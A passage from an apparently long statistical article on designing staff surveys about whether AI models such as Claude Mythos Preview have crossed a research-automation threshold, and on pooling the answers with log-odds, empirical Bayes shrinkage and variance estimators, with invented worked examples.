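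The increase from two to four is hard to interpret because both the model and the participants changed. The February survey had deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff. Recruitment can affect the results as much as the model does. For an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic recruited through internal channels and direct outreach, which may attract people who already like using the tools.

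Respondents may also be unclear about what they are estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of a fourfold "productivity uplift", in which the company would be equally happy if it lost its AI and every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in one. This is a much stronger claim than that an employee finishes certain tasks four times faster. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

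An analyst could take the logarithms of these multiples and pool them in the same way as probabilities. But Anthropic published only the median of the 130 answers, so an outsider can't estimate their spread. A multiple of individual output also doesn't translate into a probability of crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity, since other inputs stay fixed and extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

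### Asking a question that someone can settle

A better survey would use an event that people can check later. "Could become a drop-in replacement" is a poor choice. According to Anthropic, some of the five people who gave high answers in February had been judging an easier or different threshold. Whether a model meets the description also depends on how hard people try, so the forecasts can't be checked if nobody builds the scaffolding.

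A question about the same capability might read: "On 1 June, three reviewers from outside the model's team will draw ten week-long tasks at random from the work waiting for entry-level researchers. An agent built on the model, using whatever tooling four engineers have finished by then, will attempt each task without help. What is the probability that the reviewers accept at least eight of the ten results?"

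This is narrower than the threshold, so employees also need to estimate how likely the model is to meet the threshold if it passes the test, and how likely if it fails. Suppose an employee gives the model a 20% chance of passing, a 50% chance of meeting the threshold if it passes, and a 2% chance if it fails. Their overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%. A colleague who thinks the model will probably pass but that the test proves little may also reach 12%. The separate answers show whether people disagree about the model or about the meaning of the threshold, and the test result will eventually show how good their estimates of passing were.

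Participants should be able to give any percentage, as METR recommended, or odds such as 1 in 2,000 for very small chances. Alternatively, METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", which would be a large improvement but would still group all probabilities below 1% together.

A study's main result can be a change between two small probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced generalist forecasters. It asked for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert answered 0.3%. The institute then asked for the same probability on the condition that AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching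 a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the median rose to 1.5%. A form whose lowest option was "below 50%" would not have recorded this fivefold increase. Researchers could also run the troubleshooting test straight away, so they could check whether the condition had been met even though an epidemic of that kind may never happen.

### First answers and repeat answers

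Each employee should answer alone, before discussing the questions or learning what colleagues or managers think. Once people have heard a senior colleague's estimate, an analyst can't recover what they would have answered without it. Somebody outside the team that decides on the model's release should collect the answers, and the survey's title should not suggest a preferred result.

Asking employees the same questions a second time lets the analyst estimate the within-expert variance, σ². None of Anthropic's published results include such an estimate. Employee i's two log-odds answers to a question, zᵢ₁ and zᵢ₂, both contain the same settled view, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the noise. If the noise in the two answers is independent, their difference has variance 2σ², and half the average squared difference is an estimate of σ².

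Take the five answers from the previous section, with invented repeats.

| Employee | First answer | Repeat | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | −0.23 |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | +0.54 |
| 5 | 30% | 25% | −0.25 |

The average squared change is 0.15, which makes σ² about 0.075. Subtracting this from the variance of the first answers, 1.17, leaves about 1.09 as an estimate of the between-expert variance, A. Nearly all of the spread in this panel is therefore real disagreement. If the repeats had been much further from the first answers, the same spread could have come mostly from people who were unsure what to write. However, five pairs give only a rough estimate.

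If people remember their first answers and copy them, σ² will look too small. Waiting a week or two between rounds helps, as does placing the question among others or asking for the probability that the model fails the test. A long interval can make σ² look too large. If staff receive a new version of the model or see new test results in between, some of the change in their answers will come from learning, and the analyst will count it as noise. The survey should therefore keep the evidence fixed between rounds, or at least ask what each person has seen since the first.

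### Recording who answered and publishing the answers

Along with each probability, the form should record the person's role, how many hours they have used the model, and which version and tooling they used. Anthropic said that some of the usage behind its February survey involved versions other than the final one, but did not break this down by person. METR recommended that future surveys describe what access participants had, and for how long.

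These details determine which pooling model is reasonable. An analyst who knows only that 16 people work at Anthropic may treat them as exchangeable. If half of them have used the model every day for a month and the others have tried it twice, that assumption fails, and the analyst should at least put them in separate groups. The details also help with the dilemma Anthropic described, of whether to ask heavy users, who know the model well, or people whose work is more typical. With the details recorded, an analyst can survey both groups and compare their answers.

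The developer should then publish one anonymous row per person, containing the first answer, the repeat, any later revision, a broad role and a range for hours of use. In a panel of 16, an exact job title could identify someone, so the groups have to be fairly coarse. If even coarse groups could identify people, the developer can publish the probabilities in one list and the totals for roles and usage in another, but readers then can't see how the probabilities relate to role or usage.

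Published survey results should show which answers are missing. Outsiders learned of the missing answer in the Claude Opus 4.6 survey only because METR had access to private correspondence and later reported what it found. Publishing each respondent's answers in a separate row would have shown the gap to every reader. It would also let outsiders fit a different model, leave out one group, or check how much the average depends on a single person.

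### Letting the panel talk

People who answer privately may misunderstand the question or lack a fact that a colleague knows. Delphi and a related method, the IDEA protocol, are meant to solve this problem by letting people revise their answers after seeing those of others.

Delphi keeps the exchange between participants anonymous and usually in writing. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each participant first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible one and a best estimate. A facilitator shows everybody the answers without names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The participants then answer again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers mathematically. Participants don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

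The lowest and highest values describe how unsure a person feels, which is different from within-expert variance. Someone who answers "between 1% and 20%, probably 5%" every time gives a wide range but has no within-expert variance, because their best estimate never changes.

For a panel from one company, the choice depends mainly on who would be in the room. A live discussion exposes misreadings quickly. If Anthropic had used one in February, all 16 participants would have heard the same clarification, including any who had taken the threshold to be harder than intended. But an employee may not want to defend a high estimate in front of a manager whose product launch depends on a low one. Delphi's anonymous comments give junior staff more protection, though people in a small team may still recognise who wrote an argument. A reasonable compromise is to have an outside facilitator explain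 the question to everyone at once, and to keep the arguments about the model anonymous and in writing.

The repeat question has to come before the discussion, because a change of mind afterwards may reflect a good argument rather than noise. The first answers also give a better estimate of the between-expert variance, since discussion tends to bring people's answers closer together. The final answers may give a better estimate of the centre of the distribution if the discussion brought out new evidence. If the average moves a long way between the first and final answers, the developer should publish both averages and the arguments behind the change.

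## Estimating the hyperparameters step by step

Suppose eight employees of an AI developer each give a probability that a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Their answers, invented for this example, are 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. They then answer a second time. Half the average squared change in log-odds is 0.6, which is the estimate of the within-expert variance, σ². A typical person's two answers therefore differ by about 1.1 in log-odds, or a factor of three in the odds. These employees are much less consistent than the five in the previous section.

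### From eight answers to a fitted prior

The analyst first converts each answer to log-odds. The eight values add up to −16.41, so their mean is −2.05, which converts back to 11.4%. This is the estimate of M, the mean of the prior.

The next step is to measure the scatter. The squared distances from the mean add up to S = 11.13, and dividing by N − 1 = 7 gives a sample variance of 1.59. This estimates A + σ², the sum of the between-expert and within-expert variances. Subtracting σ² = 0.6 leaves A = 0.99.

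The fitted prior is therefore N(−2.05, 0.99). Within one standard deviation of its centre, it runs from 4.5% to 26%, and about 95% of it lies between 1.8% and 47%. Like any prior fitted to one question, it describes the settled opinions of people like these eight, so an error they all share would shift the whole prior.

Shrinkage multiplies each answer's distance from the mean by B = 0.99/1.59 = 0.62, so every answer moves 38% of the way to the mean.

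| Answer | People | Log-odds | Distance from mean | Squared distance | Shrunken log-odds | Shrunken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | −3.89 | −1.84 | 3.39 | −3.20 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 2 | −2.94 | −0.89 | 0.80 | −2.61 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 2 | −2.20 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −2.14 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 1 | −1.39 | +0.66 | 0.44 | −1.64 | 16.3% |
| 30% | 1 | −0.85 | +1.20 | 1.45 | −1.30 | 21.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.00 | +2.05 | 4.21 | −0.77 | 31.6% |

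The posterior variance of each settled opinion is Bσ² = 0.37. For the person who said 50%, the range within one standard deviation of the estimate is 20% to 46%, which is too narrow because it treats M and A as known. The formula also ignores what that person knows that the others don't, which could be a reason not to move their answer at all.

The estimate for an individual depends heavily on σ², although the centre stays at 11.4% whatever σ² is. If the repeat answers had given a σ² of 0.3, the 50% answer would shrink only to 40%. With a σ² of 1.2, it would shrink to 18%. If σ² were above 1.59, the estimate of A would be negative, the analyst would set it to zero, and all eight people would get the same estimate of 11.4%.

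If each expert answered only once, the analyst needs an assumption to estimate σ². *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes a Bayesian method that attributes some disagreement to differences in evidence and treats any remaining disagreement as noise, with no input from the user. The method had a lower squared error than simple averaging on forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. But it relies on a model of how much informed people should disagree, so asking everyone twice is safer.

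### Other ways to estimate the between-expert variance

Subtracting the noise variance from the sample variance is an example of the method of moments, in which the analyst sets a statistic equal to its expected value and solves for the unknown. The sample variance, S/(N − 1), has expected value A + σ², so the estimate of A is S/(N − 1) − σ².

The second method, maximum marginal likelihood, chooses the values of M and A under which the observed answers would have been most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

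−(N/2) ln(A + σ²) − Σ(zᵢ − M)²/(2(A + σ²)).

For any A, the best M is the average of the eight answers, −2.05. Substituting this value and maximising over A gives A + σ² = S/N = 11.13/8 = 1.39, so A is 0.79. This method underestimates A on average, because the analyst computed the mean from the same eight answers. They are therefore closer to that mean than to the true M, and dividing by eight doesn't correct for this.

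Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects the problem by removing M before estimating A. One way is to average the likelihood over all possible values of M, weighting them equally. This adds ½ ln(A + σ²) to the expression above, which changes N to N − 1 in the first term. The maximum is then at A + σ² = S/(N − 1), as with the method of moments, so A is again 0.99.

When every answer has equal noise, the formulas for B differ only in the number that multiplies σ²/S. Maximum marginal likelihood gives 1 − Nσ²/S, the method of moments and REML give 1 − (N − 1)σ²/S, and the James–Stein rule gives 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S. The James–Stein estimate of 1 − B is right on average, as is the method-of-moments estimate of A. For the eight employees, the three formulas give B as 0.57, 0.62 and 0.73, in that order, and shrink the 50% answer to 29%, 32% and 37%. The choice of formula would make little difference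 in a panel of eighty.

The moments and REML estimates differ when some answers are more precise than others. Suppose the person who said 50% had answered six times, with an average of exactly 50%, so their noise variance is 0.1 while everyone else's is still 0.6. The best estimate of M is now a weighted mean with weights 1/(A + σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the noise variance for person i, and it is a little over 12%. The estimates of A vary much more.

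| Method | A, equal precision | A, 50% answer more precise |
|---|---|---|
| Method of moments, unweighted | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| Paule–Mandel | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| REML | 0.99 | 1.36 |

Under the Paule–Mandel method, the analyst adjusts A until the weighted sum of squares, Σ(zᵢ − M)²/(A + σᵢ²), equals N − 1. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) states that this is the same as the empirical Bayes estimator Carl Morris discussed. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies, uses the same two-level model with studies in place of experts, and its statisticians have compared these methods at length.

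The gaps between methods can be far larger than in the invented panel. In *Median-unbiased estimators for the amount of heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Viechtbauer (2021) analysed ten studies whose noise variances ranged from 0.002 to 0.079. REML gave a between-study variance of 0.203 and Paule–Mandel gave 0.219, but the popular DerSimonian–Laird method, a weighted version of the method of moments, gave only 0.061, because it weights each study by its precision alone and the two most precise studies happened to agree closely. Subtracting the average noise variance from the plain sample variance would have given about 0.23.

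Veroniki and colleagues reviewed the existing simulations and favoured Paule–Mandel, along with REML for continuous data. They found that maximum marginal likelihood often has the smallest squared error, but has a large downward bias when the true variance is large and there are few studies. Setting negative estimates to zero biases the moments estimators upward.

Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*, then ran a new comparison, simulating 5,000 meta-analyses per setting with 2 to 100 studies each. They dropped plain maximum likelihood from the main results because it was clearly inferior. Paule–Mandel estimates were considerably too high when studies differed greatly in size. They recommended REML, but warned against relying on any of these estimates when there are few studies.

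When everyone on a staff panel answers the same number of times, the sample variance minus σ² is an adequate estimate of A and is easy to check by hand. If some people have answered more often than others, REML is a reasonable default. Running Paule–Mandel as well is worthwhile, because a large gap between the two estimates would show that the answers contain little information about A.

### The fitted mean is an old pooling rule

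The odds for the eight answers are 1/49, 1/19, 1/19, 1/9, 1/9, 1/4, 3/7 and 1. Their product is about 1 in 13.4 million, and its eighth root gives odds of 1 to 7.78, or a probability of 11.4%. This matches the fitted mean, because averaging logarithms and converting back always gives a geometric mean. Combining estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds is called logarithmic pooling, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging the experts' log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to understand it.

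When all the answers are equally precise, the centre of the empirical Bayes prior is the geometric mean of the odds people gave, so a developer that publishes only the centre could have calculated it without empirical Bayes. Shrinkage doesn't change the central estimate either, since the shrunken answers have the same mean log-odds as the raw ones. The method does add an estimate of A and a revised estimate for each person.

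The main alternative is linear pooling, the plain average of the probabilities, which here gives 16.5%, compared with 11.4% for the logarithmic pool. Much of the difference comes from the person who said 50%. Without that person, the linear pool would fall to 11.7% and the logarithmic pool to 8.8%. Very low answers affect the logarithmic pool more. If the person who said 2% had said 0.01%, the linear pool would fall only to 16.3%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 6.2%.

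*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to logarithmic pooling because log-odds have no limits, so one unreliable person can move the average as far as they like, whereas in a large group no single probability can move the linear average much. But a careless 50% distorts a linear pool more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools several runs of an AI forecasting system, gives an example in which one run in five fails and defaults to 50% while the rest forecast 95%. The linear average falls by about nine percentage points and the log-odds average by about four. The paper describes its preference for log-odds as empirical rather than formal.

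A second objection in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to one when a question has more than two outcomes. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to the other two. Pooling the log-odds separately gives about 32.5% for each outcome, for a total of about 97%. Yes/no questions don't have this problem, since the pooled probabilities of yes and no always add up to one. But a survey would have it if it asked whether a model will cross a threshold this quarter, later this year, or not at all. Rescaling the three results fixes the total, but the pooled chance of "this quarter" then depends on how the survey divides up the remaining time.

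An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the experts' estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) explains that only the logarithmic pool has this property. Suppose the eight employees see a test result that all of them consider three times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. Updating the logarithmic pool of 11.4% gives 27.8%, and so does pooling the eight updated estimates. Under linear pooling, updating first gives 32.1% and pooling first gives 37.2%.

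These properties don't show which number is closer to the truth. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) address that question by starting from how the answers arise and deriving the rule that recovers the correct probability. The linear average gives the correct probability when each answer is right under a different reading of the question and nobody knows which reading applies. One of their examples is a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the correct probability is 55%, the average of the two.

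Logarithmic pooling is exact under narrower conditions. It is exact if the sources repeat the same evidence, but if they are also calibrated they will give the same probability, and the linear average is then equally good. It is also exact if two sources have independent evidence and each reports twice the log-odds that evidence justifies. Eight employees with independent evidence would each have to report eight times the log-odds their evidence justifies. If they did not exaggerate, it would be right to multiply the odds, as in the supra-Bayesian example of five calibrated experts, but few people who have read the same internal test reports have independent evidence.

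The two-level model provides a different reason for averaging log-odds. It treats each answer as a common centre plus errors that are as likely to be one unit too high as one unit too low in log-odds. If that is right, averaging the log-odds is the natural way to estimate the centre, and averaging the probabilities gives too high an estimate whenever the centre is below 50%. For example, errors of one unit either way turn 10% into 3.9% or 23%, which average nearly 14%.

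The fitted prior can serve both purposes. An analyst who thinks the employees are all estimating the same thing, with errors, should use its centre of 11.4%. Another analyst may believe that one employee has interpreted the threshold correctly, or has the right model of the evidence, without knowing which one. That analyst should average the probabilities the employees would give as settled opinions, rather than their noisy answers. This average is 14.9% under N(−2.05, 0.99). The plain average of the answers is higher, at 16.5%, mainly because it includes the noise.

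Forecasting data give logarithmic pooling some support. Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on their 166 geopolitical questions using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A moving average of the raw probabilities did worst, at 0.111, while a log-odds model with no bias correction scored 0.100. But a linear average recalibrated on past outcomes scored 0.104, so much of the raw average's disadvantage came from excessive caution, which recalibration can correct. The methods also smoothed the forecasts over time in different ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using log-odds instead of probabilities.

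A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation that also favours pooling log-odds. The simulated experts all follow the same stream of evidence but stop at different times, so the more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who have seen more of it. Staff who differ mainly in how long they have used a model may resemble these experts. If they differ mainly in how they understand the threshold, Tammet and colleagues' Cambridge example is a closer match. A developer can easily publish both pooled estimates, and a reader who sees 11.4% next to 16.5% will know that the choice of pooling rule matters.

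### Counts of yes and no

Some surveys collect yes/no answers instead of probabilities. Suppose each of the eight employees looks at ten tasks and says whether the model could complete each one unaided. Normal distributions fit counts like these badly, especially near zero, and the usual replacement is the beta-binomial model:

θᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

xᵢ | θᵢ ~ Binomial(n, θᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of times person i says yes in n answers, and θᵢ is that person's underlying rate of saying yes. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is m = a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. Averaging out θᵢ gives the marginal probability of a count x,

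C(n, x) × Β(a + x, b + n − x)/Β(a, b),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n, and Β(·,·) is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that any statistics package can compute. The analyst can multiply these probabilities over the panel and maximise the product, or match moments. The variance of the counts should be

n m(1 − m)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

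The invented counts are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their mean is 2.5 out of 10, so m is 0.25. Their sample variance is 4.29. If all eight people had the same underlying rate, the expected variance would be 10 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 1.875. The ratio of the two variances is 2.29, so ρ is 1/7 and a + b is 6. The fitted prior is therefore Beta(1.5, 4.5).

After seeing x, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), with mean (a + x)/(a + b + n). The estimate is 7.5/16, or 47%, for the person who said yes six times, and 1.5/16, or 9%, for the person who never said yes. Each estimate is 10/16 as far from the prior mean as the person's raw proportion, almost the same fraction as in the log-odds example. The analyst doesn't need repeat answers, because the binomial distribution gives the noise variance, as it did for the batting averages. This assumes that each person's ten answers are independent given θᵢ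 and that the tasks are of similar difficulty.

The rate θ is also not the probability that the model can do a given task. Someone who thinks every task has a 40% chance of success, but says yes only above 50%, has a θ of zero.

With one yes/no answer per person, n is 1, so the term containing ρ disappears and the variance is m(1 − m) whatever the value of a + b. This means we can't estimate how much people disagree from the number of yeses. For example, two yeses from eight people could mean that everybody has a 25% tendency to say yes, or that two people would always say yes and six never would.

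Experts can also give a whole beta distribution for a success rate. The logarithmic pool of several beta distributions is another beta distribution, with averaged parameters. *Combining probability distributions* (2021), an earlier draft by Carvalho and colleagues, includes an example in which four experts put the chance that a unit survives at 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%. With equal weights, the pool is roughly Beta(7.96, 0.90). Its mean is 90%, although the four experts' means average only 84%, because the expert who said 95% has by far the narrowest distribution and narrow distributions count for more in a logarithmic pool. After nine successes in ten trials, the pool becomes Beta(16.96, 1.90), and its mean stays at 90%.

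### Answers of 0% and 100%

A single answer of 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero, and such answers are common. Satopää and colleagues had at least one answer of 0% and one of 100% on each of their 166 questions, and changed these to 1% and 99%. They found that any reasonable replacement gave similar results. They cite other researchers who used 2% and 98%, or who discarded everything outside a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

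That reassurance comes from questions with hundreds of forecasters. If the lowest of the eight employees had said 0% instead of 2%, recoding the answer as 1% would give a pool of 10.5% and an estimate of 1.4 for A, while recoding it as 0.1% would give a pool of 8.1% and an estimate of 3.7. Discarding the answer would give a pool of 14.3%, which is higher than the pool with the original 2%.

A better approach is to treat the answer as interval-censored, meaning that the analyst knows only the range in which it lies. Someone who rounds to whole percentages and says 0% has a figure below 0.5% in mind, or −5.29 in log-odds. For any answer between l and u in log-odds, the marginal likelihood contains the probability of landing in that range,

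Φ((u − M)/s) − Φ((l − M)/s), where s = √(A + σ²),

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 0%, l is minus infinity and the second term vanishes. Fitting the panel this way by maximum marginal likelihood, with the other seven answers as exact values, gives a centre of 9.0%. The analyst hasn't had to invent a number for the 0% answer, though the normal distribution now determines how far below 0.5% it is likely to be.

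The same formula applies to ordinary rounding. If "10%" means anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, the range is 0.57 wide in log-odds, and rounding adds a variance of about 0.03, which is negligible beside a σ² of 0.6. Coarse tick-boxes can add too much variance to ignore.

### When everyone ticks "below 50%"

Suppose the eight employees had faced a form with two options, "below 50%" and "50% or above", and all had ticked the first. The upper limit of that range is 0 in log-odds, so each person contributes Φ(−M/s), and the marginal likelihood for the panel is

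Φ(−M/s)⁸.

This rises towards 1 as M falls but never reaches 1. For any A, a lower M fits slightly better, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite M, and the prior mean tends towards a probability of zero. The next table uses s² = 1.59, as in the original example.

| Centre of the prior | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.9999998 |

The answers are strong evidence against a centre of 50%, but they hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%, or from one in a billion. A program that maximises the likelihood will keep lowering M until the improvement is too small for its stopping rule, then print whatever value it has reached. That value might look like a confident finding of negligible risk, although all eight employees could have had 45% in mind. More employees wouldn't help if they all ticked the same box. The beta-binomial model fails in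 the same way when nobody says yes, because the maximum-likelihood estimate of m is then exactly zero.

A full hierarchical Bayes analysis gives a finite answer because of the prior for M. But the likelihood is almost flat below 1%, so the posterior there has practically the same shape as the prior. Anyone publishing such a result should show it for several priors.

Even when the answers are mixed, the two-option form can't determine both M and A. If two of the eight tick "50% or above", the likelihood is highest when Φ(−M/s) equals 6/8, which is true whenever M = −0.67s. The centre is 37% if A = 0 and 17% if A = 5, and both fit the data equally well. One cut-off provides only one proportion, and the analyst needs at least two to estimate both M and A.

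If the form had used boxes divided at 1%, 10% and 50%, three of the eight original answers would fall from 1% up to 10%, four from 10% up to 50%, and one at 50% or above. Maximum marginal likelihood then gives a centre of 16% and an A of 1.2, compared with 11.4% and 0.79 from the exact answers. The centre is higher mainly because the two people who said 10% are at the bottom of their box. The estimates are finite, but letting people write down a number would have avoided the distortion with no extra effort.

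## Working with a dozen experts or fewer

We estimated the between-expert variance, A, at 0.99 in the previous section and then treated that figure as exact, but eight experts are too few to estimate a variance that precisely. Under the two-level model, the sum of squared deviations S, divided by the true total variance A + σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. With seven degrees of freedom, a chi-squared variable falls between 1.69 and 16.0 in 95% of cases. Since S is 11.13, the 95% interval for the total variance runs from 11.13/16.0 to 11.13/1.69, or about 0.7 to 6.6.

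If the within-expert variance σ² is 0.6, the between-expert variance A could be anything from 0.1 to 6. Each answer should move about 86% of the way to the mean at the low end of that range, but only 9% at the high end. The estimate for the person who said 50% could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 45%. This range is too narrow, because σ² is estimated from only eight pairs of answers and has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 2.2.

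The next table shows how slowly the problem shrinks as the panel grows. The middle column gives the ratio of the upper end of the 95% interval for the total variance to the lower end.

| Experts | Upper end ÷ lower end | Standard errors either side of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,100 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 2.36 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.09 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

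Asking the same eight people many more times would reduce the noise in each answer, but would still leave only eight settled opinions from which to estimate A.

The panel's mean is less affected. Its standard error is √(1.59/8), or 0.45 in log-odds. If the variance were known, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of −2.05, which gives 5% to 24%. Because the variance is estimated, the correct multiplier is 2.36, from Student's t distribution, and the interval widens to between 4% and 27%. Neither interval allows for an error shared by all the experts.

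### When the estimate is zero

Sometimes the experts' answers vary less than expected from noise alone. The analyst then sets A to zero, which gives complete pooling, where every expert's estimate becomes the group mean.

The estimate of A is often zero in small panels whose members really do disagree. If σ² were 0.6, about 8% of panels of eight would produce an estimate of zero when the true A was 0.99, and about 30% would when it was 0.3. Morris and Tang (2011) note in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* that examples occur in every field, including a much-studied data set on eight schools.

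An estimate of zero for A also makes the plain formula for the variance of a settled opinion, Bσ², equal zero, as if the analyst knew each person's view exactly. Uncertainty can also be understated, though less severely, when the estimate is above zero. Morris and Tang warn that when software fits A by maximum likelihood or REML, 95% intervals may contain the true value only 50% to 80% of the time. The intervals are too narrow because the software tends to underestimate A and then doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

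### Five of 16 and four of 18

Anthropic's staff surveys are a real example in which the AI model is the repeated unit. For Claude Opus 4.6, five of 16 employees gave one of the higher answers before the follow-up. For Claude Mythos Preview, the total could be four or five out of 18, because Anthropic didn't state whether the one person who thought the model was already a replacement was also one of the four who gave it a 50% chance. A total of four makes the gap between the models larger, which favours finding a difference.

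The proportions are 31% and 22%, a gap of 9 percentage points. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the best estimate of it would be 9/34, or 26%, and the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.265 × 0.735 × (1/16 + 1/18)) = 0.15,

or 15 points. The gap is therefore smaller than ordinary sampling noise. In terms of variances, the two proportions have a sample variance of 0.0041, while sampling noise alone would produce 0.0115 on average. The estimate of the variance between models is −0.0074, which becomes zero, and the fit gives both models 26%. Any count from four to eight for Claude Mythos Preview would have led to the same estimate of zero.

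This doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 39 points lower for Claude Mythos Preview to 21 points higher. The two differed clearly on other tests. On an unpublished machine-learning task, for example, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

The estimate of zero also depends on which answers the analyst counts. Comparing Anthropic's February headline of 0 of 16 with 4 of 18 gives a standard deviation between models of about 14 points instead of zero. But this compares a survey that had a follow-up with one that didn't. The February question also asked about a chance of more than 50%, so someone who put the chance at exactly 50% in April might not have counted as a yes in February. If some employees took part in both surveys, the counts aren't independent.

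Adding an earlier survey doesn't make the estimate more reliable. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 people, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. None thought it could, though two called it a near-complete replacement. Counting this as 0 of 18, and using the first answers from the other two surveys, gives a standard deviation between models of about 13 points. Counting it as 2 of 18 gives about 2 points. With only three surveys, one decision about how to count answers can determine the estimated variance. The surveys also differ in their wording and in who took part.

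### Repairing the fit

Several methods keep the basic empirical Bayes approach but correct some of its overconfidence. Carl Morris's corrections change both the shrinkage and the variance. When every answer has the same noise, the proportion of the distance that each answer moves towards the mean is

1 − B = ((N − 3)σ²/S) × P(χ²(N−1) ≤ S/σ²) / P(χ²(N−3) ≤ S/σ²),

where χ²(n) is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom. The part before the multiplication sign is the James–Stein rule, and the ratio of probabilities keeps the result below 100%. For the eight employees this gives 27%, compared with 38% from the method of moments. The variance of person i's settled opinion is then

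Bσ² + (1 − B)σ²/N + v(zᵢ − z̄)²,

where v is the variance of the shrinkage factor, for which Morris and Tang also give a formula. The middle term allows for error in the panel's mean. The last term allows for error in the shrinkage, which matters most for people far from the mean. For the person who said 50%, the estimate rises from 32% to 37%, and the range within one standard deviation changes from 20%–46% to 21%–55%.

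These formulas amount to a full Bayesian calculation with a flat prior on A, which treats every value of A from zero upwards as equally plausible at the start. When the noise differs between people, Morris and Tang approximate the calculation by multiplying the likelihood by A before maximising it. In *Rejoinder* (2011), Morris stresses that this adjustment is only a method of approximation, and that how well the results perform depends particularly on the flat prior. The *R* package *Rgbp* (2016) extends the method to counts, so an analyst can use it for yes/no surveys.

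A simpler method, from *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013), adds a penalty to the log-likelihood that rules out a variance of zero. The default penalty is the logarithm of the standard deviation √A, which falls to minus infinity as A approaches zero. When maximum likelihood gives zero, the penalised estimate of the standard deviation is about one standard error above zero, so it remains consistent with the data. The drawback is that a panel in complete agreement will still appear to disagree a little. The method also gives only a single value of A, and any calculation that treats this value as exact will understate the uncertainty.

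The bootstrap estimates how large that uncertainty is. In the parametric version, the analyst simulates many new panels from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and measures how much the results vary. For the eight employees, 95% of the new estimates of A would lie between zero and about 3.0. But every panel is simulated using the original estimate of A. If that estimate is too low, the simulated people will be too much alike, and if it is zero, they will differ only through noise. Morris and Tang mention work by Li and Lahiri that avoids the problem of a zero estimate by starting the bootstrap from an adjusted estimate like Morris and Tang's.

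The methods so far assume that settled opinions follow a normal distribution. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if this is wrong, an ordinary 95% interval may contain the true value as little as 74% of the time, even when the analyst knows the variance. They keep the usual estimate but widen the interval so that it has 95% coverage even under the least favourable distribution with the same variance. They also set a floor on the estimate of A. When noise is equal across experts, the floor is 2σ²/N, so with eight experts no estimate is shrunk by more than 80%.

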